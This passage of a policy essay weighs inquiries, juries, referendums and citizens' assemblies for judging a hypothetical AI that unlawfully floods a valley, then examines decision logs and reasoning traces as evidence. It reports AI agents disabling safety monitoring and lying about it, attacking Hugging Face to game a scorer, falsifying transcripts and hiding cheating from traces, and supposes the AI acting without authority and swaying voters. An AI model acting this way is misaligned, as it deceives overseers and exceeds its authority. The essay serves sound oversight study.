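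| **Who pays?** | Taxpayers, through a special budget | Taxpayers, through a regular budget | The developer or outside donors |
| **Who can refuse access?** | Few people, though privilege protects some records | Few people, within limits set by statute | The developer |
| **Must it publish?** | Often the government decides | Usually | Only if the agreement says so |

The main weakness of a commission is that the government usually decides whether to have one. The minister might delay it, or write terms of reference that cover the AI's forecast but not the contract with the developer. A standing investigator could secure the evidence the next morning without needing permission. It could also examine cases that no resident could take to court, such as a night when the system opened the gates but the storm turned away.

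Aviation has the best-known system for investigating without assigning blame or liability. Under the rules of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The idea is that pilots and engineers will speak more openly if the investigator is not also building a case against them.

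Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, an automated system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, including Boeing's design, maintenance and the crew's response. American prosecutors dealt with blame separately, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the US regulator about the system.

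That division of labour would work well for much of the flood, where a bad forecast, a missing deputy and a dead telephone might all have contributed. But everyone agrees that an airliner should not crash, whereas many people in the city will think the gates should have opened. An accident investigator can explain why they opened, but cannot assume that the goal is to prevent a recurrence, because whether it should happen again is part of the dispute.

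Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, propose a permanent US Office of Government Integrity to oversee government technical systems and disclose their misuse. They think accountability relies too heavily on courts. Officials might be less candid with this office than with air-crash investigators, who leave blame to others, because the office would expose wrongdoing. The proposal is preliminary and sets aside operating costs and possible legal challenges.

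Private evaluators can start sooner than a new commission, since a developer can give them its records on the day it discovers a problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents within weeks. But a developer that invites evaluators can limit what they see, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient. A developer also cannot give evaluators access to the minister's files. In the flood case, an evaluator would be a useful witness on the model but should not be the only investigator.

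### Can experts forgive a breach of the law?

The valley's residents could object that no expert commission has a mandate to excuse the flood. Nobody elected the hydrologists, and their expertise, like the AI's forecasts, cannot settle how much risk the valley should bear for the city. Cohen and colleagues make the related point that relying only on technical expertise crowds out what the people affected know. A resident might know that half the valley has no mobile signal and could not have received the warning.

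For the most part, a commission can establish the facts and leave the decision to forgive or condemn to a body with the authority to make it. The Robodebt victims' second claim shows how useful those facts can be to others. But a commission can still decide a lot through its choice of words. If it reports that the flood was "necessary", it has already judged how hard the system should have looked for alternatives and how much danger the city should have tolerated, and the legislature would find it hard to disagree.

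The commission should instead report the facts legislators need, including the drawbacks each alternative would have had, and let them decide whether the conduct was necessary. It may also need to give an opinion on whether the government met a legal test, as Canada's Rouleau Commission did on the emergency powers used in 2022. That opinion should be separate from the findings of fact, so that a court can reject it without reopening the inquiry. The legislature should then have to respond to each finding by a fixed date.

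### Investigators who come from the industry

A smaller danger is that many of the people able to examine the AI will have worked for the company that built it, own shares in it, or hope to work there. Even honest examiners may share the company's assumptions about which failures are normal. Cohen and colleagues describe how wealthy firms fund experts and conferences, and how suppliers of government software can influence what an agency sees.

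The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and a congressional committee concluded in 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest. Crash investigators also depend on manufacturers, but they keep more control. The National Transportation Safety Board lets a manufacturer's engineers help gather facts, but it excludes the manufacturer's lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself.

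A flood inquiry could do the same. The developer's engineers would run the model and explain its records, while the inquiry's staff would choose the tests and write the conclusions. Those staff should disclose their past employers and investments. Engineers from a rival company could check the work, although they might be too eager to find fault.

The danger is smaller because much of the inquiry, like most of what legislators need to know, does not require AI expertise. Conflicts of interest also arise when no technology company is involved, as Brereton's did. He had declared his conflict, so disclosure alone was not enough. An investigator with a personal connection to the minister or the developer should leave the case entirely and let someone else choose the replacement.

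## Should citizens decide, by jury, assembly or referendum?

Investigators have no mandate to forgive the flood, however carefully a government chooses them. Gross and Locke both make the people the last judge of an official who breaks the law. One reason to take them literally is that the public includes both the families who lost their homes and those whose homes stayed dry, while a judge or a hydrologist probably belongs to neither group. A government can ask citizens through a jury, a referendum, or an assembly of people chosen by lot.

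### Juries

A criminal jury can excuse an official who broke the law because it gives its verdict without reasons, and in most common-law countries the prosecution cannot appeal against an acquittal. Jurors who think the defendant broke the law for a good reason can acquit him even if the judge tells them he has no defence. The Justice Gap, a British legal magazine, traces these "perverse" verdicts back to 1670, when a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of preaching to an unlawful assembly.

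The best-known modern case is that of Clive Ponting, an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence. In July 1984 he gave an opposition MP, Tam Dalyell, information that contradicted the prime minister's account of a British submarine's sinking of the Argentine cruiser *Belgrano* in 1982. The government prosecuted him under the Official Secrets Act. *Briton's Trial Opens for Breach of Secrets Act*, a 1985 press report, says his lawyers admitted that he had passed on the information but argued that telling an MP did not harm the interests of the state. The judge directed the jury that those interests were the same as the policy of the government of the day. *Houdini Ponting*, in The Spectator, remarked that odds of 50–1 against an acquittal would have looked reasonable after that direction. The jurors, whom the security services had vetted, acquitted him.

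Ponting was not quite the official Gross has in mind, because he admitted the facts but denied the crime. His acquittal left the law as it was. In the House of Lords the next day, a peer with experience of such cases said he would have expected a direction "of precisely that sort" from the judge (Hansard (1985)). Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that week that she would not limit the Act to national security (Hansard (1985)). Irish Legal News' *Clive Ponting's timely legal legacy* credits the trial with the reform of the Act in 1989. But the new Act has no public-interest defence, so an official who did the same today would have a weaker legal argument.

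Nobody outside the jury room knows why the jurors acquitted him. That secrecy has one advantage for an AI administrator, because a reasoned judgment excusing the flood might teach thirty copies of the system when they may open the gates, while a bare acquittal would teach them much less. But it would also leave the valley's families without an explanation. If prosecutors charged the minister and the jury acquitted her, the jurors might have thought the flood justified, blamed the developer, or doubted the evidence. A jury also needs a human defendant, and if the jurors came from the city, the act on trial might have kept all their houses dry.

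### The Arginusae generals

Athenian citizens judged their officials directly, most notoriously after a naval battle in 406 BC. The Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands but failed to rescue the crews of its own wrecked ships, and the generals blamed a storm.

Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that Theramenes, one of the captains who had stayed behind to pick up survivors, led a campaign against the generals. His supporters filled the Assembly with people in mourning clothes posing as relatives of the dead, and bribed a man called Callixeinus to accuse the generals. The resulting proposal was to judge all the generals by a single vote. When Euryptolemus challenged this as unconstitutional, most of the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. Another speaker then moved that the Assembly judge the challengers by the same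 vote as the generals, and Xenophon reports that they had to withdraw the challenge.

Euryptolemus also argued that the storm had made a rescue impossible. One of the generals accused of failing to rescue others had needed rescue himself, having escaped on a disabled ship. The citizens first voted for separate trials. After a procedural objection, they voted again, chose to judge the generals together in a single vote, and condemned all eight who had fought in the battle. They executed the six who were in Athens. The Athenians soon "repented", in the translation on the Perseus online library, and voted to bring complaints against those who had deceived them, including Callixeinus.

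Xenophon disliked Athenian democracy, and a later historian, Diodorus, describes the mourners as real relatives. But even in Xenophon's account the crowd was not simply bloodthirsty, since it had just voted for separate trials. The generals might well have lived if there had been a fixed rule that each defendant gets a separate verdict, and a few weeks' delay.

### The Swiss votes on Covid-19

In a referendum, a government puts the question to every voter. Switzerland held three on its Covid-19 Act, and Swissinfo describes the Swiss as the only people in the world who could vote on laws for managing the pandemic.

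| Date | What voters decided on | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The act of 2020 | 60.2% |
| November 2021 | Changes that parliament had adopted in March 2021 | 62.0% |
| June 2023 | Extending some of the act's provisions to mid-2024 | 61.9% |

All three votes concerned a statute that was already in force. The Swiss constitution lets parliament bring an urgent law into force at once, but if opponents collect 50,000 signatures and then win the vote, the law lapses a year after parliament passed it. This is a good way to end emergency powers that the public dislikes. However, voters do not rule on anything the government has already done, and in these three votes no official was asking for forgiveness.

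Voters also had to accept or reject each package whole. *Swiss voters approve government's pandemic response in referendum* (Goillandeau, 2021) reports that the changes in the November 2021 vote included more financial aid. The changes also covered the certificate that people had to show to enter restaurants, so someone who wanted the aid but opposed the certificate could not vote on them separately.

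Losing three times did not persuade the opponents. The Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* page presents the 2023 vote as a decision about keeping powers ready for new variants. After that vote, the right-wing politician Jean-Luc Addor said that 40 percent of the population was still against the measures. But the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* records a turnout of 42.5 percent, so most of the electorate did not vote. The no votes came from only about 16 percent of the electorate, and the yes votes from about 26 percent.

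### Uruguay's amnesty

Uruguayans have voted on whether to forgive officials for crimes much worse than an unlawful flood. The armed forces ruled the country from 1973 to 1985. In 1986 the new parliament passed the Expiry Law, which protected soldiers and police from prosecution for abuses in those years. Opponents forced a referendum in 1989, and about 56 percent voted to keep the law.

Opponents of Uruguay's amnesty for dictatorship-era abuses tried again to overturn it by plebiscite in October 2009 and narrowly failed. The share of voters who upheld the law was 52 percent according to Sharnak and Parente's *From Cautious Optimism to Backlash* (2025) and almost 53 percent according to Human Rights Watch's *Uruguay plebiscite undermines justice* (2009). A week before the vote, Uruguay's Supreme Court had found the law unconstitutional, but the ruling covered only one alleged murder (JURIST,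 *Uruguay voters reject referendum to end amnesty for dictator-era rights abuses*, 2009).

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights then took up the case of the Gelman family. In 1976 the Argentine military abducted the poet Juan Gelman's son and pregnant daughter-in-law, María Claudia García, in Buenos Aires. They killed the son and sent García to Uruguay, where she gave birth and then disappeared. A police officer's family brought up the baby. When Juan Gelman sought justice in Uruguay, the Expiry Law blocked him.

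In *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011), the court ruled that the law could no longer prevent anyone from investigating such crimes or punishing those responsible. It said that public approval "does not automatically or by itself grant legitimacy under International Law." Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum on constitutional law, takes the judgment to mean that democracy also requires limits on power and protection for fundamental rights.

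Gargarella (2015), in *Democracy and Rights in Gelman v. Uruguay*, objects that the court treated Uruguay's Expiry Law like the amnesty that Argentina's generals gave themselves before leaving power. A freely elected parliament had passed the law and voters had upheld it twice after long public debate, but the court dismissed all this in fewer than ten lines. He argues that people reasonably disagree about rights, and that judges do too and settle their disagreements by majority vote. One reply is that Uruguay had also joined the human rights treaty democratically. Gargarella answers that creating a court only begins the debate about what it may decide.

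Gargarella is right that the votes deserved a better answer. The best answer probably concerns who was able to vote. The disappeared could not, exiles had to travel home to do so, and García, an Argentine, would have had no vote even if she had lived. A majority can decide that it would rather not imprison old soldiers, but it is much harder to see how it can forgive them on behalf of García, whose family was still looking for her body.

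The ruling did not lead to many trials. Parliament cancelled the law in October 2011, but in February 2013 Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down key parts of the repeal and held that the time limit for prosecuting the dictatorship's crimes had run out. Sharnak and Parente report that between 1989 and 2018 the Inter-American Court ordered states 135 times to investigate, prosecute and punish, and that states fully complied in three cases.

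### Turkey changes its mind

Turkish voters granted the leaders of the 1980 coup immunity from prosecution and later removed it. In 1982, under military rule, more than 90 percent approved a constitution that included the immunity. On 12 September 2010, exactly thirty years after the coup, 57.88 percent voted for amendments that ended it, according to the election-support organisation IFES.

The next day, rights groups asked prosecutors to charge Kenan Evren, the coup's leader, although Arab News reported that some lawyers thought it was too late. A trial began in April 2012, and in June 2014 Evren and the only other surviving leader received life sentences (JURIST's *Turkish court sentences two surviving members of 1980 military coup to life* (2014)). Both men died the following year, before their appeals had finished.

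It is hard to say how many people in Turkey's 2010 referendum were voting about the coup. The package contained 26 amendments, including one that enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 17, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre. A government that wanted voters to approve the flood could similarly add a tax cut to the question. The 1982 vote also shows that a large majority means little if opponents could not campaign freely.

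### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people than a referendum, and they have far more time to consider the question. Organisers invite people at random and select a group that resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Members hear and question experts and people with a stake in the matter, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Organisers often call a small assembly a citizens' jury, but it cannot convict anyone.

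No assembly appears to have judged an unlawful emergency act. The closest example is from England, where the health secretary issued notices early in the pandemic that let health bodies share patients' data more widely. There was little public consultation beforehand (Laverty et al., 2024, *The power and promise of transparency*). About a year later, three citizens' juries of 18 members each examined some of the resulting programmes. Each jury spent 36 hours over eight days (University of Manchester, *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing*). The organisers asked jurors how strongly they supported the decision to introduce each programme in 2020. A ratifying body would ask a similar question about an administrator's conduct in a flood.

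The NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Citizens' Juries on Health Data Sharing in a Pandemic* reports that at least 87 percent of jurors broadly supported every programme they judged. But while 77 percent were "very much in support" of OpenSAFELY, a research service, only 38 percent felt the same about a national data store, which many found not transparent enough. The jurors distinguished between the emergency measures, as a body judging the motorway, the pumps and the gates would have to do.

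The example has limits as a precedent. Wellcome Genome Campus' *Data Sharing in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that the health secretary had acted under regulations from 2002. The jurors were therefore not asked to excuse a breach of the law. The organisers matched jurors to the population, but recruited them through job websites rather than by random draw and paid them £60 a day. NHSX, a government unit for health technology, helped to fund one of the juries, according to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester.

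Research on assemblies has revealed more about whether people accept their verdicts than about whether the verdicts are good. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, reported in *Mini-publics, (lack of) representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs*, Germann found that involving an assembly can make a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership matter. Pilet et al. (2023) found that disengaged citizens' support for assemblies depends on whether they expect to like the result.

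People who take part in a decision seem more willing to accept losing. *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly*, by Blais, Daoust and colleagues, studied an assembly of about 100 people held in June 2023, and the National Civic League's *Why Even the "Losers" Embraced the Outcome* reports that members on the losing side accepted the outcome. That is encouraging, but those members had spent time with their opponents and had a chance to persuade them, while most of the valley's residents would only read about the verdict in the news.

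A government can also waste an assembly by ignoring it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) note in *Scaling Up* that earlier studies had overlooked how this might damage public trust, and they designed an experiment in Ireland to test it. A minister who convenes an assembly on the flood should promise in advance to accept its verdict or to give parliament her reasons for rejecting it.

An assembly would be most useful for deciding how much danger the authority may impose on 400 families to protect a city. It would be less useful for judging how close the levee came to failing, because members could not learn enough hydrology in 36 hours. They would need an independent report first, so they probably could not start until some months after the flood. This delay is not a serious drawback, because Switzerland's first referendum came about nine months after parliament passed the act, and the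 English juries took at least as long.

### Who could sway the verdict?

In Xenophon's account, Theramenes had to find a crowd of fake mourners and dress them in black to sway the Athenian assembly. A river authority's AI could reach voters more easily, because it may already have a phone number for every household in the city for flood warnings. Before a referendum, it could tell each family how deep the water would have been in their kitchen if the gates had stayed shut. Even if every message were accurate, people in the valley would have no comparable way to reach those voters. The developer could also pay for advertising to protect its contracts on twenty-nine other rivers.

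A hundred assembly members are easier to protect than half a million voters. The organisers can keep their names secret until the verdict, have them meet in person, and let the valley's representatives check the evidence before anyone else sees it. But every member relies on the same briefing, so if the AI's developer helped to write it, one slanted paragraph could influence all hundred. Whichever method the government chooses, the authority should stop the system from sending anything except safety warnings until the vote is over.

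### When the city outvotes the valley

Suppose the city has 400,000 adults and the valley has 800, two for each home. In a referendum the valley would cast one vote in every 501, so its residents could change the result only if the city was almost evenly split. Random selection would not help them much either. The chance that an assembly of 100 people includes nobody from the valley is about

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

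or 82 percent. An assembly could match the population almost perfectly and still contain nobody whose house had flooded.

The organisers could reserve seats for the valley. Ten seats out of a hundred would ensure the other members heard from people who had lived through the flood, but the ten could lose every vote. Fifty seats would give the valley real power, but its residents would be judging their own claims, and Germann's results suggest that people in the city would notice the imbalance.

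The vote could also require a majority in the valley as well as in the city, which would give the valley a veto. Switzerland has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of cantons as well as of voters, though the Covid-19 Act needed only a majority of voters. The city would stay dry whatever the valley decided, and a refusal to ratify would only leave the flood unlawful and the residents' claims intact. A veto over blame is harder to justify, since 800 people would then decide whether a nationally elected minister had done wrong.

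The government could instead choose the assembly from people who live on other rivers. They would not know whether the next storm would put them in the city's position or the valley's, so they would have good reason to take both seriously. Residents of both places would testify but not vote. The drawback is that the reason for asking citizens was largely that they had borne the harm or the benefit, and these members would have borne neither. This still seems the fairest of these arrangements for deciding whether opening the gates was wrong.

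No jury, assembly or referendum should decide whether the valley gets compensation. The Gelman judgment does not settle this directly, because it concerned disappearances, not damaged houses. It would be much more relevant if people had drowned and the city had then voted against an investigation. But a vote on compensation would have the same problem as Uruguay's votes, because most voters would be giving up someone else's claim. Even the valley's residents could not give up one another's claims. If 390 of the 400 families voted to accept a settlement, the other ten should still be able to sue.

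## What can decision logs and reasoning traces prove?

An assembly of people from other rivers would have to judge what the AI did that night, though none of its members saw it. If a human engineer had opened the gates, they could ask her what she knew. They could question the AI too, but a new run of the model would normally have no memory of the storm, so they would depend on what the system recorded at the time.

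A decision log is a time-stamped record of what the AI received, did and caused, such as a gauge reading at 23:40 and a command to the gates at 00:12. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards a decision, such as a passage weighing the city against the valley. Investigators can check a log against the gates, the telephone network and the river, but a trace is harder to check because it is mostly about why the system acted.

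### What the records have to show

A ratification is valid only if the ratifier knew the material facts, so the body judging the administrator's conduct in the flood case needs answers to at least five questions.

| Question | Most useful record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did the AI know? | Log of the readings and forecasts it received, with times | Does not show how much weight it gave them |
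| Which options did it see? | Trace, and a log of the simulations it ran | It may have considered options it never wrote down |
| Why did it open the gates? | Trace, checked by running the model again | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Did it try to reach a human? | Telephone company's call records | A call may ring in an empty room |
| Did it disclose everything? | Its report, compared with other people's records | Some events leave no outside record |

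The question about the telephone is probably the easiest to answer, because the telephone company has no stake in the verdict. Establishing what other options the system had is harder. If it never considered asking the power company to release water early, that option will not appear in the log or the trace, and investigators will learn of the omission only by asking engineers what else could have worked.

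The AI's own report cannot prove that it disclosed everything. In October 2026 an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring system and then falsely told its user that it had not, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

Outsiders' records can fill some of the gaps. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing to one another. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. They also noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected to OpenAI. Fortune reports that they inferred staff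 had found out and shut the agents down. This inference is plausible, but it is based on timing, and OpenAI's internal records would be much better evidence of what its staff knew.

### Keeping a log that others can trust

A missing entry is evidence that an event did not happen only if the system would have logged that event. The authority should therefore number every entry and have the system write one each minute even when nothing happens, so that any gap is visible.

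The log should also be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can change it without leaving a sign. Each entry usually contains a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If somebody later alters the 23:40 gauge reading, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the authority should also send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes. These checks only reveal later changes, so they can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

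Somebody also has to keep the log for long enough. The EU's AI Act deals with this in three articles on "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, which in the flood case is the river authority.

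None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers.

Even then, they might not help the valley much. The listed fields include safety components for road traffic and the water supply, but flood defences are not listed, so the Act might cover the motorway closure more clearly than the gates. Six months is also short, since Australia's royal commission on Robodebt began about seven years after the scheme did. A river authority should keep its storm records for decades, as it presumably keeps the engineering drawings of its dams. None of the three articles covers tamper-evidence either.

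### Tracing the act to a person

Even a perfect log might not identify who is accountable for a command. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. In the flood case, the system had working access to the gates but lacked the minister's signed order, and a log of its credentials would still look regular.

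As a remedy, the paper proposes a legal registry that would tie each AI system to at least one identified legal person. Software would check each of the system's acts against machine-readable legal instruments, which could include the statutes in force at the time. For the gates, the registry would identify the river authority, and the check would record that no signed order existed. A ratifying body could then establish within minutes, instead of months, which system acted, what authority it lacked and which legal person was responsible.

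The proposal is untested, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions and agents outside the framework among its limits. A working check might block the command, in which case the body would be judging whoever gave the system a way around the check. A registry entry also contains nothing about why the system acted.

### Why a reasoning trace can mislead

There is good experimental evidence against treating a reasoning trace as a confession. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

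Silence in a trace is therefore weak evidence. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that an improper consideration, such as the power company's revenue, influenced the decision. If a model mentions such influences 25 percent of the time and never invents them, a trace that does not mention revenue lowers the chance only to

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43,

or 43 percent. The 25 percent comes from test questions on a model of early 2025, so nobody should apply it directly to a river authority's system. Investigators would need to measure the figure for the model that opened the gates.

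A model can also give reasons afterwards that have little to do with what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the one, which is the method taught in school.

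In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the legal scholar Pasquale (2025) worries about officials who adopt such explanations as their own. In one of his examples, Nevada planned to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which a human referee would then approve or revise. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale thinks accountability means a person giving an account, and he cites an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which judges held that a minister who had read only a summary of people's representations had not considered them. Similarly, a minister who hands parliament the AI's trace after the flood has not given an explanation of her own.

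Developers can make traces less informative without meaning to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with a penalty for writing about cheating in its trace. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If a developer trained the river system to produce traces that investigators like, the traces would lose much of their value as evidence.

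A trace is more believable when it counts against the system that produced it. Courts treat people's statements in a similar way, because people seldom admit to something discreditable unless it is true. A sentence in the trace such as "the statute requires a signed order and I do not have one" is good evidence that the system had identified the legal limit before crossing it. Investigators should look for further evidence if the trace contains a claim that the system cared only about saving lives.

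### Inferring motive from the Hugging Face records

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn about AI agents' motives from their records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI's premises. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

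They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test, not to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning supported this conclusion, and so did their situation. Many had already worked out the required answer but believed they would fail unless they appeared to have found it in the approved way, so stealing answers would have gained them little. This evidence from their situation makes the conclusion considerably stronger than one based only on quotations from their reasoning.

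The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A ratifying body would need a finding like this to tell a knowing breach from an error.

But part of the evidence was false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one recorded action that did not match what had happened. Every case the investigators found was an obvious small test. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI's own report similarly found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", but the company did not answer when asked whether that meant there had been some,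 according to *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (Satter, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues are less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident. They estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. These reviewers made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5 percent of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

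OpenAI also controlled much of the process. It set the period under review, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they revised their report substantially after they got the larger set. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, but they stand by their conclusions.

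They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation should cover both and could take weeks or months.

Records can also show what people knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. If a similar alert had reached the river authority before the storm, it would matter more to the case against the minister than anything in the AI's trace.

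### The cost of reading the records

OpenAI's search for other incidents shows that reading logs after the fact can take a lot of computing power and time. The company is examining about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised processors, according to Information Age. A person reading without a break would need 66 million years (The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*). By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and said the review would take months (The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*).

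At US$500,000 a day, or about A$717,000, the search would use up the Robodebt commission's whole budget in six weeks.

One river produces far less data than OpenAI does, but the problem is similar. If the authority keeps everything in one enormous store, only an organisation with a lot of computing power can find the hour that matters, and that organisation will also decide what to search for. The system should therefore copy the entries around any gate command into a separate file that a person can read in a day or two.

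### The Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to prove it, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. That year, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches.

Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Over the next decade and a half, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had tried and failed to get more of Horizon's data. The public inquiry's first report, in 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

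In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The court said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a figure on a screen as a real loss and leaving the defendant to disprove it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

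The presumption did so much harm because the people who had to rebut it lacked the evidence. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and the Post Office often brought the prosecutions too. The valley's families would be in much the same position if a court presumed that the river system's log was accurate.

The presumption fits an AI administrator even less well than it fitted Horizon. An accounting system that shows a false shortfall is broken, but an AI can run exactly as its developer built it and still produce a bad forecast or a misleading trace. Proof that it was "working properly" would therefore be very weak evidence that its forecast was sound or its trace accurate.

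### Who should hold the records, and who must prove what?

Nobody with a stake in the verdict should hold the only copy of the logs and traces. OpenAI already holds the only copy of much of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that California sued the company on 16 November 2026 over that attack and other alleged incidents.

The river authority's system should send each log entry, as it is written, to a standing accident investigator, or to the national auditor if there is none. The AI should be able to add entries to that copy but not change existing ones. The developer should deposit the raw traces and the exact version of the model that was running, so that engineers can repeat the decision. The published version should omit details of the gate controls, which could help an attacker, but the investigator and experts acting for the valley should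 still see them.

The authority should have to prove its whole plea of necessity, because it wants the excuse and it decided what the system would record. That includes proving that its forecast was reliable, that no lawful alternative would have worked, and that the system really tried to reach a minister.

If a record is missing, the ratifying body should presume that it would have counted against whoever had the duty to keep it. English law has applied a similar presumption since *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). In that case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, also let a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds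 evidence it was ordered to disclose.

In the flood case, if the call records are gone, the body should assume that the system did not call. If the gauge readings are gone, it should assume that the levee would have held, unless independent engineers who examine the levee can show otherwise. These assumptions should apply even if the flood destroyed the authority's servers, because a river authority should have expected a flood and kept a copy of its records outside the flood zone.

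This presumption should never help convict a person of a crime. If prosecutors charge the night-shift engineer, they must still prove their case, and a gap in the log should not count against her. Otherwise the rule would repeat the injustice of Horizon. The families' compensation should not depend on the log either, since everyone can see that their homes flooded.

The presumption also cannot establish the system's motive, and the body will often have to find that nobody can tell why the system opened the gates. It can still reach a verdict on what the system knew and did. If the call records prove that the system tried the minister once and never tried the deputy, it made too little effort before flooding 400 homes, whatever its reasons.

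## What is left to reject when the act cannot be undone?

If the call records prove that the system gave up too soon, and the legislature therefore refuses to ratify the flood, its refusal still won't undo the damage to the 400 homes.

The law of ratification mostly concerns transactions, where refusing to ratify has a practical effect. If a company rejects a purchase that its agent had no authority to make, the contract does not bind it and the seller keeps the goods. A deliberate flood is a fait accompli, because its effects are already fixed when the ratifying body meets. The body can still decide the act's legal status, who pays for it and who loses their job, but neither ratification nor rejection can undo the flood.

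Promises, like physical damage, can be impossible to undo. Once a government has given a bank a binding guarantee, the bank has rights that a later vote may be unable to remove. Switzerland's parliament faced this situation in April 2023.

### The vote on Credit Suisse

On 15 March 2023 the chairman of the Saudi National Bank publicly ruled out investing any more in Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank. Customers withdrew so much money that Credit Suisse had to ask the central bank for emergency cash that night, according to the PUK, the parliamentary commission that later investigated the rescue. By Sunday 19 March the government had arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to take over Credit Suisse. It guaranteed up to CHF 100 billion of central bank lending and promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses.

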